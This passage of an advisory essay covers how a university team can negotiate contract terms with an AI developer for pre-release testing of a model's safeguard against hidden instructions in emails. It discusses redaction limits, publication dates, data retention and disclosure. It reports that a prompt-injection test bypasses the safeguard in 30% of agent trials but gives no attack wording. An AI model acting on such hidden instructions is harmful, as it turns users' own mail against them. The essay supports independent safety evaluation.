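The confidentiality clause makes all of these dates unreliable. It has no end date and requires written consent, so the team still can't publish on 14 June if the developer hasn't replied. Read literally, it also stops the team from showing the 30% figure to a statistician in another department. Even if the developer consents to the paper, the team still needs permission to give a journal's referees the transcripts, because the developer owns them.

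### If the developer ends access or refuses consent

Suppose the developer closes the account after 400 trials, 120 of which have failed. The estimated failure rate is still 30%, with a wider interval of about 26% to 34%, so the finding still holds statistically. But the team can no longer investigate why the safeguard fails or check a repair. Under the draft, it must also return the evidence from the trials it did run, and it remains bound by the duty of secrecy.

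If the developer lets the team finish but refuses consent, the team keeps its general method and can use it on other companies' models, provided the contract lists the method as something the team brought to the project. Many labs could afford to test the same model after its release, since an agent test costs about $5.50 per attempt at mid-2026 prices, or about $5,500 for 1,000 trials. However, the team would have to write new emails because the developer owns the old ones. The developer could also argue that the team was using confidential knowledge of where the model is weak, and the developer's ordinary usage policy might forbid the test anyway.

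An unconnected lab might find the same fault independently, but the team couldn't suggest that it look.

### Redrafting the clauses

The wording below is a starting point that the university's contracts office would need to adapt to local law. The first clause replaces the 45-day review.

> The University will send the Developer each manuscript before publication. The Developer has 30 days from receipt to comment or request redactions. The University will consider the comments and decide whether to accept them. If the Developer has not replied after 30 days, the University may publish.

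The developer still has time to correct mistakes, look for leaked secrets and prepare a public response, but it can no longer block a paper by ignoring an email.

A second clause covers patents and unfixed faults.

> If the Developer names an invention in writing during the review, the University will withhold the description of that invention for up to 60 days from receipt of the manuscript. The University will also withhold instructions for exploiting an unfixed fault until the Developer fixes it, but for no more than 60 days from receipt. Neither delay applies to the University's Conclusions.

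This protects the developer's patent rights and gives its engineers two months before attackers can read the method. OpenAI asks for such time in its principles for assessors, so a developer is likely to press hard for it. The team may publish after 60 days but does not have to. If the safeguard was still failing in 30% of trials on day 60, a responsible team might well keep the working emails private for longer.

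The draft sets no limits on what the developer can remove from the paper. The new version has a closed list.

> The Developer may require a redaction only to protect its trade secrets (including the name and features of an unannounced model), its customers' data, personal privacy, security or public safety. It will identify each passage to be redacted and state which of these grounds applies. It may not require a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. The University may mark each redaction in the published text.

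The list closely follows the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which would restrict redactions to "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The letter would also put a time limit on the process. "Trade secrets" is a safer term for the team than "intellectual property", because a developer might claim intellectual property in almost anything its model writes. The sentence on unfavourable findings has a precedent in Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI.

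The next clause matters most to the paper.

> Confidential Information does not include the University's Conclusions. A Conclusion is a statement of how often a safeguard failed, or of whether the evidence supports a claim about a model's safety, with a general description of the test. The University may report a serious risk in confidence to a public safety authority at any time.

A developer's lawyer will want to know how to distinguish the team's conclusions from confidential information. OpenAI's definition of a safety claim helps. According to Constantin, the company defines it as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. "The safeguard stops hidden instructions" is such a claim, and the team concludes that the evidence contradicts it. The developer can still protect its code, its training methods and any internal records that the team has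 read.

The team also needs to keep its evidence.

> The University owns the tests it writes and the scores it calculates. Both parties may use the transcripts. The University may keep a secure copy of all three for ten years and show it in confidence to referees and to researchers checking the results. The Developer may use the tests to repair its models but will not train on those the University marks as held out.

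If the team holds out 200 of the test emails, the developer gets the other 800 to work with. The team can use the held-out emails to check the repair, although 200 trials without a failure would only put the true failure rate below about 1.5%. The held-out emails have already passed through the developer's servers, so the team has to rely on the developer's promise not to use them. Limiting who can see the copy also keeps attacks that work from reaching the public.

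The termination clause needs an end date and a short list of reasons.

> The Developer authorises the tests described in the study plan and will provide the tested model and the remaining credits until the University finishes the study or 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. The Developer may suspend access only for a serious security risk or a material breach. It will give written reasons for any suspension and will restore access when the problem ends. This agreement prevails over the Developer's online terms. The University's rights to publish and to keep data continue after the agreement ends.

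Without the authorisation, the developer could treat the study itself as a material breach of its usage policy. The developer can still act in an emergency and does not have to support an old model indefinitely. The open letter similarly says that evaluators need protection from retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering conclusion.

The clause protects only the current study. It would not help the evaluator Bak-Coleman imagines, who writes a favourable report because he wants to be hired or invited back.

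Disputes over these clauses need someone other than the developer to settle them.

> Either party may refer a dispute over a redaction, delay or suspension to a reviewer whom both parties name before the study begins. The reviewer will decide in confidence within 20 days, and the decision will bind both parties. The University may publish the undisputed text in the meantime.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear ways to escalate disagreements, though it is about evaluators who work inside a company. Transluce can already take disputes with OpenAI to a board committee. An outside reviewer would be more independent than that committee, and a private decision protects the developer's secrets better than a court case might. The parties should also agree in advance who pays the reviewer, since a right to appeal is of little use to a lab that can't afford it.

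Finally, the team needs a right to state conditions.

> The University may publish the terms that affected the research. These include the support it received, the access it had, any request the Developer refused, and the number, grounds and effect of redactions.

The developer can keep its prices and security arrangements private. Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 standard to document its conditions at OpenAI in its final report, so the developer in this case could not easily call the request unusual.

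### The new publication dates

Under the new wording, the team can publish the 30% result on 31 March, about a month before the release. Any description of an invention or instructions for the attack can follow on 30 April at the latest, unless the developer obtains a redaction.

The words "from receipt" keep the redraft's 30-day review and two possible 60-day delays from running one after another. If they did, they would last 150 days and end on 29 July, later than the 14 June date under the original draft. A team that negotiated shorter periods but forgot to specify when they start could end up worse off.

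| What the developer does | Under the draft | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Never replies | The team cannot publish | The result can appear on 31 March |
| Names an invention | 14 June, if the delays run in sequence and it consents | The result can appear on 31 March and the invention on 30 April |
| Never fixes the fault | The team cannot publish | The result can appear on 31 March and the attack instructions on 30 April |
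| Demands a redaction on 31 March | It can refuse consent until the team agrees | If the team appeals that day, the reviewer decides by 20 April |
| Closes the account after 400 trials | The team must return the data and stay silent | The team can appeal, keep the data and publish a less precise result |
| Refuses consent | The team cannot publish | The refusal has no effect on the conclusions |

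The developer may well reject the 31 March date, because even an anonymous description of an unreleased model can help a competitor. OpenAI did not let Transluce publish results on internal-only models. A workable compromise would let the team publish on the day of the release or on 1 September 2027, whichever comes first. Users would then learn about the fault on the day they get the model, which is worse than a month's warning, but the fixed date would prevent the developer from suppressing the finding by postponing the release.

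### Which clauses to negotiate first

The team should negotiate before it runs the first trial. Once the team has a result, a doctoral student may depend on the project, and the developer will know which findings it would be allowing the team to publish.

Confidentiality comes first because the other changes achieve little if the conclusions remain secret. The right to state the conditions should come second. The developer gives up little by granting it, and it makes later compromises less harmful because readers will at least know about them. The deadlines come third, and the contracts office can cite university policy on them.

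The team should discuss data and termination together, because those terms determine what it has left if the relationship breaks down. A team that has secured its data can be more flexible about access, since with 400 transcripts and permission to publish, it could still report its results after losing the account. Guaranteed access without the right to keep data would leave it with no evidence to show a referee who doubted the 30% figure.

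The appeal can come last, when both sides know which powers are left to argue over. The team can also offer concessions. Extending the review from 30 to 45 days would move the result to 15 April, still before the release. The team would give up almost nothing by licensing the developer to use its scores internally.

### A statement of terms for the published paper

METR's November assessment of Anthropic sets a good example. It opens with a short summary of the redactions that quotes Anthropic's reason for them. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put a "note on independence" above the summary, so readers see it before the results, and put the legal detail in a footnote.

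If the developer accepted the redraft and then asked for three redactions, the team might print the following under its abstract.

> The developer gave the authors $50,000 in API credits and access to a model before its release. It paid them no money and had no right to approve their conclusions. It received the manuscript 30 days before publication and could require redactions on five grounds, which the appendix lists. It asked for three redactions. The authors accepted two on security grounds, and an independent reviewer rejected the third. The main result, 300 failures in 1,000 trials, does not depend on redacted material. The developer refused a request for the safeguard's internal logs, so the authors cannot say why the safeguard failed. They have kept all the test data and will show it in confidence to researchers who want to check the result. No author has worked for the developer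 in the past four years or discussed a job with it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives four reasons for this kind of disclosure. It helps readers interpret results accurately, use them in deployment decisions, judge the evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. A team would be most tempted to cut the sentence about the logs, because it reveals a weakness. But customers can also learn from it that the developer may know more about the cause than the paper reports.

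The last sentence covers the past jobs and job discussions that AEF-1's checklist omits. If an author had left the company a year earlier, the statement should include that fact.

### When to decline the agreement

Before signing, the team can imagine that it gets the worst plausible result, its friendly contact at the company has left, and nobody there answers email. If the contract still gives a date on which the team may publish its conclusion, the remaining terms mostly affect price and convenience. The team should decline a contract that gives no such date. An open-ended hold, an unrestricted approval right, and a confidentiality clause that covers conclusions forever all fail this test.

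The team should also decline an agreement that lets it publish but requires it to hide the conditions. Readers would assume the paper was independent work and could not find out that the developer had removed part of it.

If the team declined, it would have to wait for the release and pay about $5,500 to run the test through an ordinary account, with permission if the usage policy required it. Users would be exposed to the fault in the meantime, whereas a confidential report might have led the developer to fix it before anyone was harmed. A team that finds these reasons for accepting persuasive can still do the work as a private consultancy, but it should charge for the work, keep students' theses out of it and not describe it as independent research.
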